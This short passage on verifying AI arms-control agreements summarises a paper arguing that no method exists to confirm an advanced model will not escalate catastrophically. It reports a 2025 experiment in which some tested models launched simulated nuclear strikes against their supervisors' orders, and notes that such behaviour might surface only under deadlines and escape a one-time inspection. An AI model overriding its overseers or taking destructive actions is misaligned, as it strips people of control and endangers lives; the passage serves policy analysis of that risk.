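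Agreements on how AI systems behave would be much harder to verify than agreements on how many chips a state has. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no method yet exists to verify that an advanced model will not escalate catastrophically. It cites a 2025 experiment in which some of the 12 models tested launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. An inspector who tested a model once could easily miss this behaviour, especially if it appeared only under a deadline. For now, states could check what an AI system can access, such as weapons or the networks that control them, more reliably than they could check how it would act in a crisis.
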